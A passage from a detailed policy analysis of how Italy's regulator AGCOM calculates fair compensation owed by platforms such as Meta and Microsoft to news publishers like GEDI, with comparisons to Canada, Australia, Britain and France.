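Before choosing time as its measure, AGCOM reviewed several independent estimates of how important news is to Facebook. In a 2020 article about Canada, Jean-Hugues Roy found that news made up 8.9% of the content in a sample of posts but attracted 5.3% of the interactions. In *Paying for News* (2023), Holder, Mateen, Schiffrin and Tabakovic estimated what Google and Meta owe American publishers and assumed that people spend 13.2% of their Facebook time on news.

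Holder and colleagues also reached a higher figure, 20%, by combining two other sources. One was *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), an experiment in which Allcott and colleagues asked Americans how long they spent on online news and on Facebook, and how often they used Facebook for news. Respondents reported an average of 52 minutes a day on news and almost 60 on Facebook. The other was Meta's statement to a committee of the US House of Representatives that people spent 48.6 minutes a day on Facebook.

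Putting these percentages into the invented example shows how much the compensation depends on which one is used. In each case the platform earns €1,000 million, the publisher has 29% of the market, all news posts count, R is €1 million and the rate is 62%.

| Source | What it measures | News share | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERA, for Meta | Posts with news links in the feed, worldwide | Under 3% | Under €4.8m |
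| Roy | Interactions, Canada | 5.3% | €8.9m |
| Roy | Content, Canada | 8.9% | €15.4m |
| Holder and colleagues | Time, United States | 13.2% | €23.1m |
| Holder and colleagues, with Allcott's method | Time, United States | 20% | €35.3m |

AGCOM did not use these numbers because they concern other countries and periods, but it took from them the idea of measuring time. It reasoned that advertisers pay more to reach people where they spend their time, and that longer visits give the platform more data for targeting advertisements. The argument is reasonable, but measuring time also produced the highest estimates in the literature AGCOM reviewed, so the choice favoured publishers.

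A deeper disagreement is whether any such percentage measures what news is worth. If people spend 10% of their Facebook time on news, AGCOM's method treats about 10% of the advertising revenue as coming from news. But if all the news disappeared, most people would probably look at other posts and see nearly as many advertisements, so the platform might lose only 1% of its revenue. In the methodological note, AGCOM reports that social networks make this argument, saying that they can engage people with many kinds of content and that news plays only a minor part. Szpunar likewise recognised that news is not essential to the platforms' business.

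The 1% is the relevant figure for a company deciding how much to offer, because it would not rationally pay more for news than it would lose without it. The figure is less convincing as a measure of fairness, because the same reasoning applies to sport, recipes and family photographs. The platform could lose any one of these without much harm, but it would earn nothing if it lost them all. Valuing each kind of content only by the loss from removing it would therefore leave almost all the revenue with the platform.

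AGCOM's approach avoids that result. It modelled its formula on private licensing deals, which also commonly divide revenue. But the formula may produce a figure well above what a platform would agree to pay, which makes it less useful as a starting point for a deal. A platform may also prefer to remove news, as Meta did in Canada.

### What Microsoft owed GEDI

The only sum known from these cases is much smaller than what GEDI hoped to get from Facebook. On 24 July 2024, AGCOM set what Microsoft should pay GEDI for using its articles on Bing. AGCOM blacked out the figure in its own document, but Il Sole 24 Ore's *Gedi vs Microsoft, Agcom sets fair compensation for online content* put it at $780,000 for 2021 and 2022 together, an average of $390,000 a year.

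According to AGCOM's *Comunicato stampa del 25 Luglio 2024* (2024), this was its first decision on a platform rather than a media monitoring or press review firm. AGCOM found that neither side's offer met its criteria. It used the weights in the methodological note, which it published six days after the decision.

The calculation was simpler than for Facebook because Microsoft supplied more of the data. AGCOM took Microsoft's search revenue in Italy and added revenue from other search engines that use Bing's results, such as Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. It worked out what share of the results displayed by Bing were Italian publishers' articles, and assigned that share of the revenue to publishers. GEDI's part of that amount was based on its share of clicks. Finally, AGCOM subtracted GEDI's referral revenue and applied the rate. It left out Microsoft's news portal, MSN, because GEDI already had a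 separate licence for it.

GEDI had asked Microsoft for the maximum 70% too. Microsoft replied that this would be disproportionate, because news articles were only a small part of the pages that earned the money. It also pointed out that a result at the top of the page affects advertising revenue far more than one at the bottom, and proposed five scenarios based on position. AGCOM rejected them because Microsoft decides the order of the results, using methods that publishers cannot easily check. That is a good reason to distrust Microsoft's scenarios, but it does not show that position is irrelevant. Under AGCOM's method, an article that nobody scrolled down to see counts as much as the first result.

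Bing accounts for only about 3% of search engine use in Italy, according to data Microsoft cited. If everything else stayed in proportion, a search engine with thirty times as many users would owe GEDI around $11.7 million a year. The comparison is crude, since search engines differ in how much they earn from each user and how often they display news. It is even less informative about Facebook, for which AGCOM had to estimate figures that Microsoft could look up.

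GEDI has since brought a claim against LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, and AGCOM's *Delibera 321/25/CONS* (2025) cites the same formula. These decisions could help other publishers judge what their own articles are worth, but only if they can see the numbers. A publisher negotiating with Facebook today can follow AGCOM's steps but cannot see what percentage of Facebook's revenue AGCOM attributed to news, although that percentage would be roughly the same for every Italian newspaper and contains none of GEDI's secrets.

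### The objection to the 70% ceiling

AGCOM based the 70% ceiling on deals for similar uses of content in Italy and abroad, then adjusted for other considerations, including what platforms could afford, their stronger bargaining position and the public interest in a varied press. In the note, it lists these considerations but doesn't show how they lead to 70% rather than, for example, 50%. It can revise the ceiling as market practice develops.

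AGCOM commissioner Elisa Giomi cast the only vote against the regulation, FIRSTonline reported. She objected that a 70% ceiling polarises the parties, with publishers demanding the maximum and platforms offering as little as they can. Blitz Quotidiano also linked her dissent to the complaint that AGCOM was intervening in matters that belonged in contract negotiations. The same article warned that the advertising revenue a platform earns from news would be hard to calculate, and that the arrangement would probably lead to many appeals. Giomi later also voted against the Microsoft decision.

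The GEDI cases partly support her view. GEDI demanded 70% from both Microsoft and Meta, and Meta countered with less than 10%. A party also risks little by opening with an extreme position, because AGCOM calculates the sum itself if it finds neither offer acceptable. But the ceiling was not the main reason GEDI and Meta were so far apart. Even if they had agreed on 62% from the start, they would still have disagreed about whether publishers' own posts count and how much of Facebook is news. In the invented example, those disagreements leave one side claiming €28.1 million and the other offering less than €500,000.

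Demands for a 70% rate should also become less common now that the weights are published. A publisher with 40 journalists and 3 million monthly users can see that it will get 12 points for its staff and 13 for its audience, so even with full points on everything else, its rate cannot exceed 64%.

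## Asking the regulator to set the sum, and collecting it

If a publisher and a platform cannot agree on a price, either can ask AGCOM to set it. Publishers can apply alone or as a consortium, according to AGCOM's application form, the *Modello istanza ai fini della determinazione dell’equo compenso*. Platforms have less reason to apply, since in practice they can keep showing the articles while talks continue, but one might do so to get certainty about its costs.

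AGCOM must receive the application within 60 days after the first 30 days of talks end. The applicant fills in the form, attaches its offer and supporting documents, and sends everything by certified email. AGCOM closes the case at once if a mandatory field is blank. Each application can name only one opponent, so a newspaper with claims against Meta, Google and Microsoft must file three applications.

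The newspaper also has to name the right company. In August 2023 Meta told GEDI to deal only with Meta Platforms Ireland because Facebook Italy is a separate company. Meta later pointed out that a third company provides WhatsApp.

### From the application to the decision

AGCOM sets out the remaining steps in the GEDI determination:

1. AGCOM notifies the other side, which supplies the necessary data and makes its own offer.
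2. Both sides attend a joint meeting. If they still disagree, each has five days to add to its offer or change it.
3. Within 60 working days of receiving the application, AGCOM's board decides which offer meets the criteria. If neither does, the board sets the sum itself.

AGCOM's regulation changed the 60 days in Article 43-bis to 60 working days, or about twelve weeks. Neither provision specifies a consequence for missing the deadline. AGCOM can decide even if a party it has summoned, such as a platform, does not appear.

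The procedure can move quickly. In an early case about a service that sells clients access to press articles, AGCOM summoned the parties on 14 July 2023 and they met on 27 July, according to its *Delibera 252/23/CONS* (2023). They did not reach a deal, and AGCOM adopted its resolution the same year. By contrast, GEDI and Meta did not have their joint meeting until almost fourteen months after GEDI applied.

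### What the choice between offers rewards

The procedure resembles final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must pick one side's figure. That rule encourages moderate offers, because if one side's offer is extreme, the arbitrator will probably pick the other's. But AGCOM can reject both offers, so the parties have much less incentive to be moderate.

Suppose AGCOM would value a newspaper's articles at €4 million, the newspaper asks for €9 million and the platform offers €3 million. An arbitrator who had to choose the offer closer to €4 million would pick the platform's. But if AGCOM finds that neither offer meets its criteria, it sets the payment at €4 million, so the newspaper loses nothing by asking for too much.

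AGCOM mainly checks whether each offer takes account of the criteria in the statute and whether AGCOM can retrace the calculation. A party gains most when its offer is the only one that passes, because AGCOM then adopts that figure. Documenting an offer carefully therefore helps a party more than making a moderate one. In the example, the platform would save €1 million if it documented its offer properly and the newspaper did not.

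The rules do not explain what happens if both offers meet the criteria. AGCOM has to indicate "which" offer does, as if only one could. But two carefully calculated offers could easily both meet the criteria and still differ, for example because one side measures a newspaper's share of posts and the other its share of views. AGCOM might then choose the offer closer to its own estimate, which would give both sides a reason to make moderate offers.

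Publishers are at a disadvantage because they need the platform's data to calculate the sum well. AGCOM rejected GEDI's offer even though it accepted that GEDI had to approximate, since Meta had not shared its figures. A platform can therefore make it very hard for a publisher's offer to be accepted by withholding data. But it cannot easily get its own offer accepted this way, because AGCOM will also reject that offer if it cannot check the figures. AGCOM rejected Meta's offer for this reason and used its own estimate instead.

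The right to change an offer later is also of limited use. In principle, AGCOM could have determined compensation for both 2021 and 2022. It left out 2021 because the offer attached to GEDI's application covered only 2022, and GEDI added another figure too late for this procedure. Meta had objected that publishers could not exercise the right to compensation until AGCOM adopted its regulation in January 2023, but AGCOM did not exclude 2021 for that reason.

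### How twelve weeks became twenty-two months

GEDI first asked Meta for talks on 6 June 2023 and applied to AGCOM on 4 September. Sixty working days from then would have ended in late November 2023. AGCOM issued its determination on 10 July 2025, 675 days after the application. The dates that AGCOM records show where the time went:

| Period | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September to 14 November 2023 | 71 | Notice to Meta by international post, time for Meta to read GEDI's documents, and a request for GEDI's figures |
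| 14 November 2023 to 31 January 2024 | 78 | A pause for talks, at the request of both companies |
| 31 January to 25 March 2024 | 54 | The rest of the court suspension, and AGCOM's restart of the case |
| 25 March to 13 August 2024 | 141 | AGCOM's data requests and Meta's litigation over the first one |
| 13 August to 29 October 2024 | 77 | The dispute over access to documents, and preparation for the joint meeting |
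| 29 October to 4 December 2024 | 36 | The joint meeting, further private talks and final comments |
| 4 December 2024 to 10 July 2025 | 218 | No recorded step by either company |

The Lazio court's suspension of the 2023 regulation lasted three months, but it began in the middle of the pause that the companies had requested, so it added less than three months of delay. Because AGCOM treated the regulation as a general measure, it concluded that the suspension applied to every case under it. It restarted the GEDI case two weeks after the Council of State reversed the suspension.

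Meta asked for further delays throughout 2024. In March it asked AGCOM to wait for the Court of Justice to rule, and AGCOM refused in April. AGCOM did pause the case while Meta was challenging the first data request, initially until the Lazio court had ruled on interim relief and later until the Council of State had. In June Meta asked AGCOM for a hearing, which was set for 12 June, and then asked to postpone it because its court hearing was approaching. In October it asked to postpone the joint meeting. AGCOM kept the date but let Meta submit more information.

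If AGCOM had agreed to wait for the EU court's ruling, its determination would have been harder to attack. But GEDI would have had to wait two more years for a judgment that might not have helped it, so AGCOM's refusal was reasonable.

Meta's requests do not explain the longest delay. On 4 December 2024 AGCOM answered both companies' requests to see each other's final comments. It then took another seven months to decide, about two and a half times as long as its regulation allows for the whole procedure. AGCOM records no suspension in those months and gives no reason for taking so long. Meta had recently challenged the second data request and the methodological note, but AGCOM mentions no court order that stopped it from deciding. The calculation was difficult, which may account for some of the time.

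### Meta's procedural objections

Meta also argued that the wrong company had applied. The applicant, GEDI Gruppo Editoriale S.p.A., is the group's parent, and its subsidiaries publish the newspapers and magazines. It became a holding company in 2021 and no longer appears in the official register of communications operators. Meta argued that a parent company is legally separate from its subsidiaries and cannot negotiate, bring proceedings or collect money for them without authority. GEDI had not attached a special power of attorney to its application.

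AGCOM answered that the parent owns 99.85% of the dailies' publisher and all of the periodicals' publisher. The parent's legal representative had signed the application, and the parent had conducted the earlier talks with Meta. After the case opened, GEDI also submitted documents showing the powers its subsidiaries had given it in 2023.

Those powers seem a sufficient answer. But AGCOM also argued that its procedure is voluntary and its decision non-binding, and neither argument would help GEDI in a civil court. A judge who can order Meta to pay may look more closely at which company owns the rights. A publishing group would do better to collect its subsidiaries' authorisations before it applies.

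Meta's complaint that it had too little time to negotiate weakened over the course of the case. Meta told AGCOM that it had continued to negotiate in good faith, although it accused GEDI of breaking off the talks without warning. In its letter of August 2023, GEDI had offered to keep talking and to suspend the AGCOM procedure if necessary. A publisher that applies early can still make a private deal, because it can withdraw its application and AGCOM will then close the file.

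### What the determination is worth

AGCOM describes its figure as a non-binding "possible solution" and says nobody should treat it as a regulated price. The operative part of the determination states the amount for 2022 and names the court the parties can go to if they do not sign a contract. It does not order Meta to pay, and it sets no payment date, interest or penalty. GEDI cannot enforce the determination like a court judgment.

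This may seem to conflict with the judgment of May 2026, in which the Court of Justice described an authority with the power to "determine the amount". The Italian statute helps to explain the phrase. Under paragraph 10 of Article 43-bis, a party asks AGCOM for the "determination" (*determinazione*) of fair compensation, but AGCOM then only "indicates" (*indica*) an offer or an amount. The regulation uses a stronger verb, *delibera*, which means that AGCOM formally decides. AGCOM's role is similar to that of a surveyor, who can determine what a house is worth without obliging anyone to buy it.

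The Court also seems to have understood the Italian system this way. According to Canella Camaiora, it cited the Lazio court's explanation that AGCOM's decision does not force the parties into a contract. Di Giorgi also reads the judgment as leaving the negotiations a matter of private law, despite AGCOM's involvement. The Court's wording therefore does not help GEDI collect the money.

The freedom to refuse a deal makes more sense for future use than for past use. Meta can stop using GEDI's articles next year, but it cannot change what Facebook displayed in 2022. If Meta used the articles that year without the permission it needed, it infringed GEDI's rights and can still face a claim after rejecting AGCOM's figure. If no permission was needed, it owes nothing, whatever figure AGCOM named. Only a court can decide whether permission was needed in a way that binds both companies.

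The determination also covers only one year. By the time AGCOM issued it, GEDI had published another two and a half years of articles, for which it needs a new claim or a multi-year contract. A publisher that had to repeat a 22-month procedure for every year of use would fall further behind each time, so AGCOM's figure is most useful if it leads to a longer deal.

### Going to the civil courts

If Meta does not sign a contract, GEDI can sue in the section of the ordinary courts that specialises in business disputes. Meta can sue there too, for example to ask for a ruling that it owes nothing. Because the AGCOM procedure is voluntary, a publisher could presumably go to court without using it.

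The most direct claim would be for infringement of the press publishers' right. Italian courts can base copyright damages on the fee that the infringer would have paid for a licence, and AGCOM's figure would be useful evidence of that fee, though the judge would not have to accept it. Meta could challenge the weaker parts of the calculation, such as the estimate of how long people spend on news on Facebook, and could argue again that GEDI had licensed its own posts by accepting Facebook's terms. GEDI could ask the judge to order Meta to produce the revenue figures that AGCOM never obtained.

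AGCOM also mentions the action for abuse of economic dependence. GEDI would have to show that it depends on Meta and that Meta exploited this, for instance by insisting on an unreasonably low price. AGCOM's figure could help GEDI prove exploitation, since a judge could compare it with Meta's offer. Dependence may be harder to prove. Italian law presumes it when a business uses a digital platform that plays a decisive role in reaching its customers, unless the platform proves otherwise. Meta would surely reply that Facebook supplies no more than 5% of the web traffic of the largest Italian publishers.

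That figure helped GEDI before AGCOM, as a sign that people read the news on Facebook itself, but in an action for economic dependence it suggests that GEDI could manage without Facebook. An infringement claim would avoid this problem because GEDI would not have to prove dependence.

Meta could also ask the Lazio court to annul the determination. Italian law normally allows 60 days for this, so Meta would have had to act in 2025, well before the October 2026 judgment on the regulation. An annulment would remove AGCOM's figure, but GEDI could still sue for infringement.

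### Whether Meta has paid, and whether others have applied

It is unclear whether Meta has paid GEDI, reached a settlement or challenged the determination. Canella Camaiora discussed the determination in August 2026 as an example of the money at stake and mentioned neither a payment nor a challenge. Two months later, in the statement il Giornale carried, the president of the publishers' federation still hoped that the right to compensation would take full effect. This suggests publishers in general were not yet getting what they wanted from platforms, but it is weak evidence about GEDI. Meta had wanted to keep AGCOM's figure secret and would probably want to keep any settlement secret too.

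It is also unclear whether other publishers have filed claims since the judgment of May 2026. GEDI's claim against LinkedIn predates it. Many publishers had good reason to wait until the Lazio court ruled in October, because a judgment against the regulation could have left them without AGCOM's criteria mid-case.

A new claim could also stay out of public view for some time, since AGCOM publishes its determinations only after the parties have negotiated, exchanged offers and met. A publisher that asked Meta for talks the day after the Luxembourg judgment could have applied to AGCOM between mid-June and mid-August 2026. If AGCOM kept to its 60 working days, it would have decided by early November. At the pace of the GEDI case, the decision would come in the spring or summer of 2028.

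## When the platform removes news or changes its terms

The Court of Justice ruled that platforms owe publishers payment only if they use their news, so Meta could avoid paying under the Italian rules by carrying none. After the ruling, Myle warned in *Meta Must Pay Italian Publishers, EU Court Rules in Landmark Decision* that Italian news might disappear from Facebook, as Canadian news had, and noted that Meta's promise to "work constructively" with the authorities did not rule this out.

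Leaving would protect Meta only from future claims, not from GEDI's claim for 2022.

### What Meta could do in Italy

Meta could take a milder step than blocking news by switching off link previews for news sites and showing plain links, which Article 15 exempts. Facebook would then copy nothing from an article that a reader shares, so publishers would lose their argument that the preview is a reproduction. In their own posts, however, newspapers often type a summary or the opening lines above the link. If Facebook kept recommending those posts, AGCOM could still treat the text as something Meta uses. Switching off previews might cost Meta very little, and Meta could even gain if Eisenach is right that previews reduce the feed's advertising revenue.

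Meta could also show people less news. This would lower the compensation without ending it, because AGCOM's formula starts from what the platform earns from the articles. Facebook has already made news less visible, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). The study cites a 2024 article whose headline reported a 50% fall in Facebook's referral traffic to publishers in twelve months. After several years of such changes, an Italian newspaper would struggle to prove that Meta had demoted its posts because the newspaper asked for money.

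The visibility duty would prevent little of this, since it covers only search results and only during talks. If Meta removed all Italian news during the talks, it could argue that it no longer used or intended to use any, so the duty had lapsed. The newspaper could answer that the talks also concerned articles Facebook had already displayed, and that the duty exists to prevent this kind of pressure. The newspaper seems to have the better argument, but winning would only delay the removal until the talks ended.

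Competition law applies for longer. In *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026), an Associated Press report published by The Free Speech Center, a European Commission spokeswoman mentioned two relevant rules. A company may not abuse a dominant market position, and "gatekeepers" (very large platforms with special duties under EU law, such as Meta) must offer fair terms to businesses that use their social networks.

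Meta would probably break these rules if it removed only the newspapers that asked for payment, because it would be treating similar businesses differently to punish some of them for exercising a legal right. A complete withdrawal from news would be much harder to challenge. EU competition law rarely forces a company, even a dominant one, to provide a service, and the businesses that want the service usually have to show that they cannot compete without it. The largest Italian publishers would have trouble showing this because they get so little of their web traffic from Facebook. This would also weaken a claim under the Italian law on economic dependence, even though that law covers a company that arbitrarily breaks off a commercial relationship.

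### Canada's experience

Meta began blocking news for Canadian users of Facebook and Instagram in August 2023, after Canada passed its Online News Act earlier that year. The law professor Michael Geist describes the act as requiring Google and Meta to fund journalism by paying for links to news (Geist, 2026, *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*). Because the act covers links, Meta could not have avoided it by switching off previews.

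A group of Canadian researchers was already collecting Facebook data when the block began, and simply carried on. They could therefore compare the same pages before and after 9 August, the date they give for the start of the block. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) contains their main results:

- Engagement with the Facebook pages of national news outlets fell by about 64%, and with those of local outlets by about 85%.
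- Nearly half of the local outlets stopped posting within four months.
- Engagement in political Facebook groups stayed largely stable.
- Many people in those groups posted screenshots of news articles. They posted fewer screenshots than they had previously posted links, but the screenshots attracted similar engagement.

The fall in engagement with news pages was to be expected, since most of their readers could no longer see the posts. It doesn't measure how many visitors or how much revenue the outlets lost. A newspaper whose readers go directly to its website could lose nearly all its Facebook engagement with little effect on either. The number of local outlets that stopped posting is more informative, because they evidently no longer thought Facebook worth the effort.

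The results for political groups are more relevant to Meta's side. People who discuss politics on Facebook are among those most likely to miss the news, yet they remained active. This suggests that Facebook can keep such users without news links. But members of political groups are unusual users, and they had partly replaced the missing links with screenshots. Their behaviour doesn't show whether Canadians in general spent less time on Facebook or whether Meta lost advertising revenue. The researchers also compared Canada only with its own past, so other events in the same months could have affected the results.

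If Italians also responded to a block by posting screenshots of articles, Facebook would still display journalists' work while sending newspapers fewer visitors. A screenshot can reproduce much more of an article than a preview does, and it usually contains no link. Publishers could argue that Meta was still using their articles whenever it recommended the screenshots. Meta would reply, as it does about links, that its users were responsible. To be sure of owing nothing, Meta might have to detect and remove screenshots too.

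Google agreed to pay Canadian news organisations C$100 million a year until 2029 in return for an exemption from the Act, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026). The blog, which is very critical of Meta, adds that Meta's block has gaps, with some minor Canadian outlets posting stories from the Canadian Press news agency on Facebook every day. By 21 November 2026, a legal challenge over Meta's conduct had been waiting 290 days for a decision from the CRTC, Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator.

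Meta now wants to bring news back, but apparently without paying under the Act. Rachel Curran, its director of public policy in Canada, told Politico in early November that she hoped to restore news by the end of the year and that trade talks between Canada and the United States would "very likely" settle the matter. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, read this as a pressure tactic, because he could not see Meta allowing links again if it had to pay for them. MediaPolicy.ca, citing a single anonymous source, describes a rumoured deal in which Meta would restore news, get an exemption, and then seek separate AI licensing deals with the publishers it prefers.

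Canadian officials have neither confirmed the deal nor defended the Act strongly. Culture minister Marc Miller called any talks with Meta confidential, according to Global News' *Talks with Meta ‘confidential’ following reports of possible deal, Miller says*. MediaPolicy.ca also quotes Miller as saying that the Act and a similar law on streaming "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would". A parliamentary committee recommended that the government uphold the Act in trade negotiations. Paul Deegan, head of the publishers' association News Media Canada, saw "zero evidence" in August that the government was moving away from the Act, according to Legree (2026) in *News Media Canada sees ‘zero evidence’ of shift*. He still doubted the rumour in November.

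Meanwhile, taxpayers are covering more of the cost. Geist calculates that the 2026 federal budget contains roughly C$1.5 billion in new or renewed support for culture and news, including half a billion in tax credits for journalists' wages. He concludes that the government has largely abandoned its policy of making the platforms pay.

### Australia's charge on platforms that do not strike deals

Australia has tried to ensure that platforms gain nothing by withdrawing news. Its 2021 News Media Bargaining Code gave publishers and platforms a framework for negotiating payments, with arbitration as a last resort. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in February 2021, while parliament was considering the code, and restored it after the government agreed to amendments. Google and Meta then signed deals with publishers. The Australian Treasury repeats press estimates that the deals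 were worth A$200 million to A$250 million a year, of which Meta paid about A$70 million. It could not verify these figures because the contracts are secret.

The code had the same gap as the Italian rules. It applied only to platforms that carried news, so if a platform stopped carrying it, the Treasury said, there was "nothing to negotiate or arbitrate over". In 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals and said that people do not come to Facebook for news, according to The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy*. Google renewed many of its deals.

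On 20 August 2026 the Australian parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive, a charge that large platforms owe whether or not they carry news. Stan (2026) describes its terms in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*. Search and social media companies that earn more than A$250 million a year from Australian advertising owe 2.5% of that revenue. A platform can reduce or eliminate the charge by signing deals with at least eight Australian news businesses. Deals with large publishers count for 150% of their value and deals with smaller ones for 200%, but no single deal can offset more than a quarter of the charge. The measure applies from the 2025–26 financial year, according to the Australian Taxation Office's *News bargaining incentive*.

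Suppose a platform earns A$2 billion from Australian advertising. It owes a charge of A$50 million if it signs no deals. It can eliminate the charge by paying a total of about A$33 million to eight large publishers, or A$25 million to eight small ones. Removing news would not reduce the charge, so the platform does best by making deals. If it pays the charge instead, a separate law, the News Journalism Payments Act, sets how the government divides the money among news businesses, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026).

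The charge applies whether or not a platform carries news, so a platform can't avoid it by removing news. The main objection is that a platform that carries no news, and gains nothing from it, still has to pay for journalism. The CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argued in *Australia’s Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026) that late changes to the bill had not fixed its basic problems. The association had earlier called the plan a coercive and discriminatory tax. It is too early to know whether the charge will lead to new deals with Meta.

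Italy could not adopt this charge as a way of applying Article 15, because the Court ruled out payments unrelated to use. It might be able to tax digital advertising in general and spend the proceeds on journalism, since the Court did not consider ordinary taxes. But that spending would be a public subsidy, which would raise questions under EU state aid rules, and publishers would depend on the government for money they now claim as rightholders.

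### Meta's new terms and the British investigation

A platform can also keep the news and change its standard terms so that publishers give their permission for free. In October 2026 Meta published new commercial terms for businesses that use its services, including newspapers with Facebook pages. *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026), from the News/Media Alliance, an association of American publishers, quotes the main clauses. The terms let Meta use automated software to "access, index, cache, analyze, collect, retrieve or crawl" websites associated with a business, and then use the content to develop its own products. Continued use of a business account counted as acceptance, and a business that objected had to stop using Meta's services commercially.

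After an outcry, Meta removed the word "train" from the list of permitted uses and limited the remaining uses to "advertising and business products". The publishers thought this changed little, because the terms did not define such products. Meta said that newspapers could still block its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The publishers answered that their own advertisements would not work unless they allowed Meta's advertising crawler, and that the terms did not restrict what Meta could do with the pages it collected.

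The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, opened an investigation into Meta on 30 October. Britain had left the EU before the deadline for transposing Article 15, so the CMA is relying on the general ban on abusing a dominant position. It is concerned that Meta could take content from publishers' websites and use it in its own products, including AI features, without giving publishers a choice. The CMA says this could amount to imposing unfair trading conditions on thousands of businesses (CMA, 2026). It must first establish that Meta is dominant in a relevant British market, and then that the terms abuse that position. It has reached no conclusion on either point.

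Stanciuc (2026) reported in *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers' content for AI* that Meta told Reuters there were "no grounds" for an investigation because it had already promised to consult publishers before changing its terms. Meta spokesman Andy Stone had said earlier that the company wanted accurate information about products for sale on other websites and was not trying to scrape news sites. The publishers reasonably reply that if Meta does not want their articles, it can write that into the terms.

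Meta postponed the terms from 30 October to 20 November, then paused them, and on 5 November took down the preview. By then courts in Norway and Brazil had also issued preliminary injunctions against the terms, according to Tameez (2026), in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*. The British case continues despite the pause because it also covers Meta's existing terms (CMA, *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms*, 2026). Southern (2026), in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*, reports that the advertising terms still in force already let Meta crawl advertisers' websites, including for training. The CMA expects to gather its first evidence until January 2027, after which it could close the case or send Meta a formal statement of objections.

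Terms like these could weaken the Italian system less visibly than a block would. Meta already argues that newspapers license their Facebook posts by accepting its conditions, and the new terms would give it a similar argument for the articles on their websites. Many small titles could not realistically refuse, because they would have to give up their Facebook pages. The Norwegian publishers who won the injunction see the same danger and want Meta to use their journalism in AI products only under separate, voluntary and paid agreements. They also want a guarantee that Meta will not marginalise publishers that reject the new terms.

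In a separate inquiry, the CMA is also asking about Meta One, a Meta subscription service, after a small business association raised concerns about companies that post external links on Facebook and Instagram without paying a fee. The CMA has not decided whether to act. Newspapers charged such a fee would be paying Meta for the links that bring them readers.

### Is news worth little to Meta, or is Meta bargaining?

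Meta says it withdraws news because news contributes little to its business. Publishers tend to see the withdrawals as threats meant to deter governments from passing payment laws. There is evidence for both views.

Meta's behaviour suggests that news does not earn it much money. It has blocked news in Canada for more than three years. If the block were a bluff, Meta would probably have given in by now, especially since Google had shown that it was possible to buy an exemption. Meta also let its Australian deals lapse while news was still on Facebook, and it seems to have reduced the visibility of news over several years.

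But Meta has also used withdrawal to bargain. It restored news in Australia in 2021 after obtaining changes to the code, and it now offers to restore news in Canada as part of a trade agreement. If news were worthless to Meta, it would have little reason to want it back. Blocking news in Canada, a small part of Meta's worldwide market, can also benefit the company beyond the money it saves there, because other governments may hesitate to pass a similar law after seeing what happened to Canadian newspapers.

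The two explanations fit together quite well. A company's threat to leave is credible only if it would lose little by leaving, and Meta's is credible because Facebook can apparently do without news more easily than many local newspapers can do without Facebook. News may still be worth something to Meta, but less than publishers ask for it.

The Canadian evidence cannot show how much less. To find out, researchers would need to compare Meta's figures for the time people spent on Facebook, and the advertising revenue it earned from them, in Canada and in similar countries before and after August 2023.

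Meta has less reason to block news in Italy than it had in Canada. The Canadian law provides for binding arbitration and covers links. In Italy, Meta can reject AGCOM's figure and keep showing the articles while it argues in court about whether it uses them at all. That could change if an Italian civil court ordered it to pay a large sum for newspapers' own posts. Meta would then have to choose between paying, switching off previews and removing news, and its decision to block news in Canada suggests that it would seriously consider removal.

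## Applying the ruling in other EU countries

Every EU country must give publishers the exclusive right in Article 15, but none has to copy Italy's additions to it. The Court of Justice held only that EU law allows those additions if they meet certain conditions. Governments can still leave payment to private talks and ordinary lawsuits.

National courts have less choice because the interpretation binds any national court that faces a similar issue, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Member States may make provision for publishers of press publications* (2026). If Spain passed a law like Italy's and Meta challenged it, a Spanish court could not hold that Article 15 bars regulators from the negotiations altogether. It would have to check the Spanish law against the Court's conditions, and it could refer new questions if the law contained something the Court had not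 considered. The ruling helps publishers much less in countries without such a law, because a court cannot use it to create a regulator.

A legislature drafting a law, or a court reviewing one, can turn the judgment into these questions:

- Can a publisher still refuse permission, or give it for free, after an authority has named a price?
- Do the duties to pay, negotiate and disclose data apply only to platforms that use the articles or intend to?
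- Does the law leave the right as Article 15 defines it, without extending it to bare links, for example?
- Does it demand only the data needed to value the articles, and are its penalties proportionate?
- Can a platform reject the authority's price?

The Court did not make the last point a condition, but a binding price would be hard to defend as proportionate.

French law exempts very short extracts unless they replace the article or spare people from reading it. Under Italian law, the only test is whether people still need to read the article. If the exemption has to mean the same thing in every EU country, at least one of these long-standing laws probably transposes it wrongly.

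### France's expired deals

France passed its law in July 2019, two years before Italy. Under the French law, no regulator sets payments. The law bases payment on the platform's direct and indirect revenue from the articles, while AGCOM counts only direct advertising revenue. Platforms must also give publishers the information needed to value their work. When talks failed, publishers turned to the Autorité de la concurrence, the French competition authority, which can act against companies that abuse a dominant position.

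The first target was Google, which changed how it displayed news when the law took effect and obtained most publishers' permission without paying. The authority ordered Google to negotiate in April 2020, fined it €500 million in 2021 for disobeying, accepted its commitments in 2022, and fined it another €250 million in 2024 for breaking some of them.

Meta paid French publishers at first. In December 2021 it signed a deal with Apig, an alliance that represents more than 300 newspapers. The deal covered October 2019 to January 2025 and contained one licence for Meta's existing services and another for Facebook News, a separate tab of selected articles. The Facebook News licence accounted for most of the money, and Meta closed the tab in France in December 2023.

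New talks began in September 2024. Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 26-MC-01 du 8 juillet 2026* (2026) describes how Meta calculated its first offer. For two weeks in late 2024, Meta replaced link previews with plain links for a sample of French Facebook users and measured how much less often they used Facebook than other users did. It assumed that its French revenue would fall by the same percentage without previews. It then counted only the part of that lost revenue attributable to links posted by ordinary users, and allotted Apig's members a share of it.

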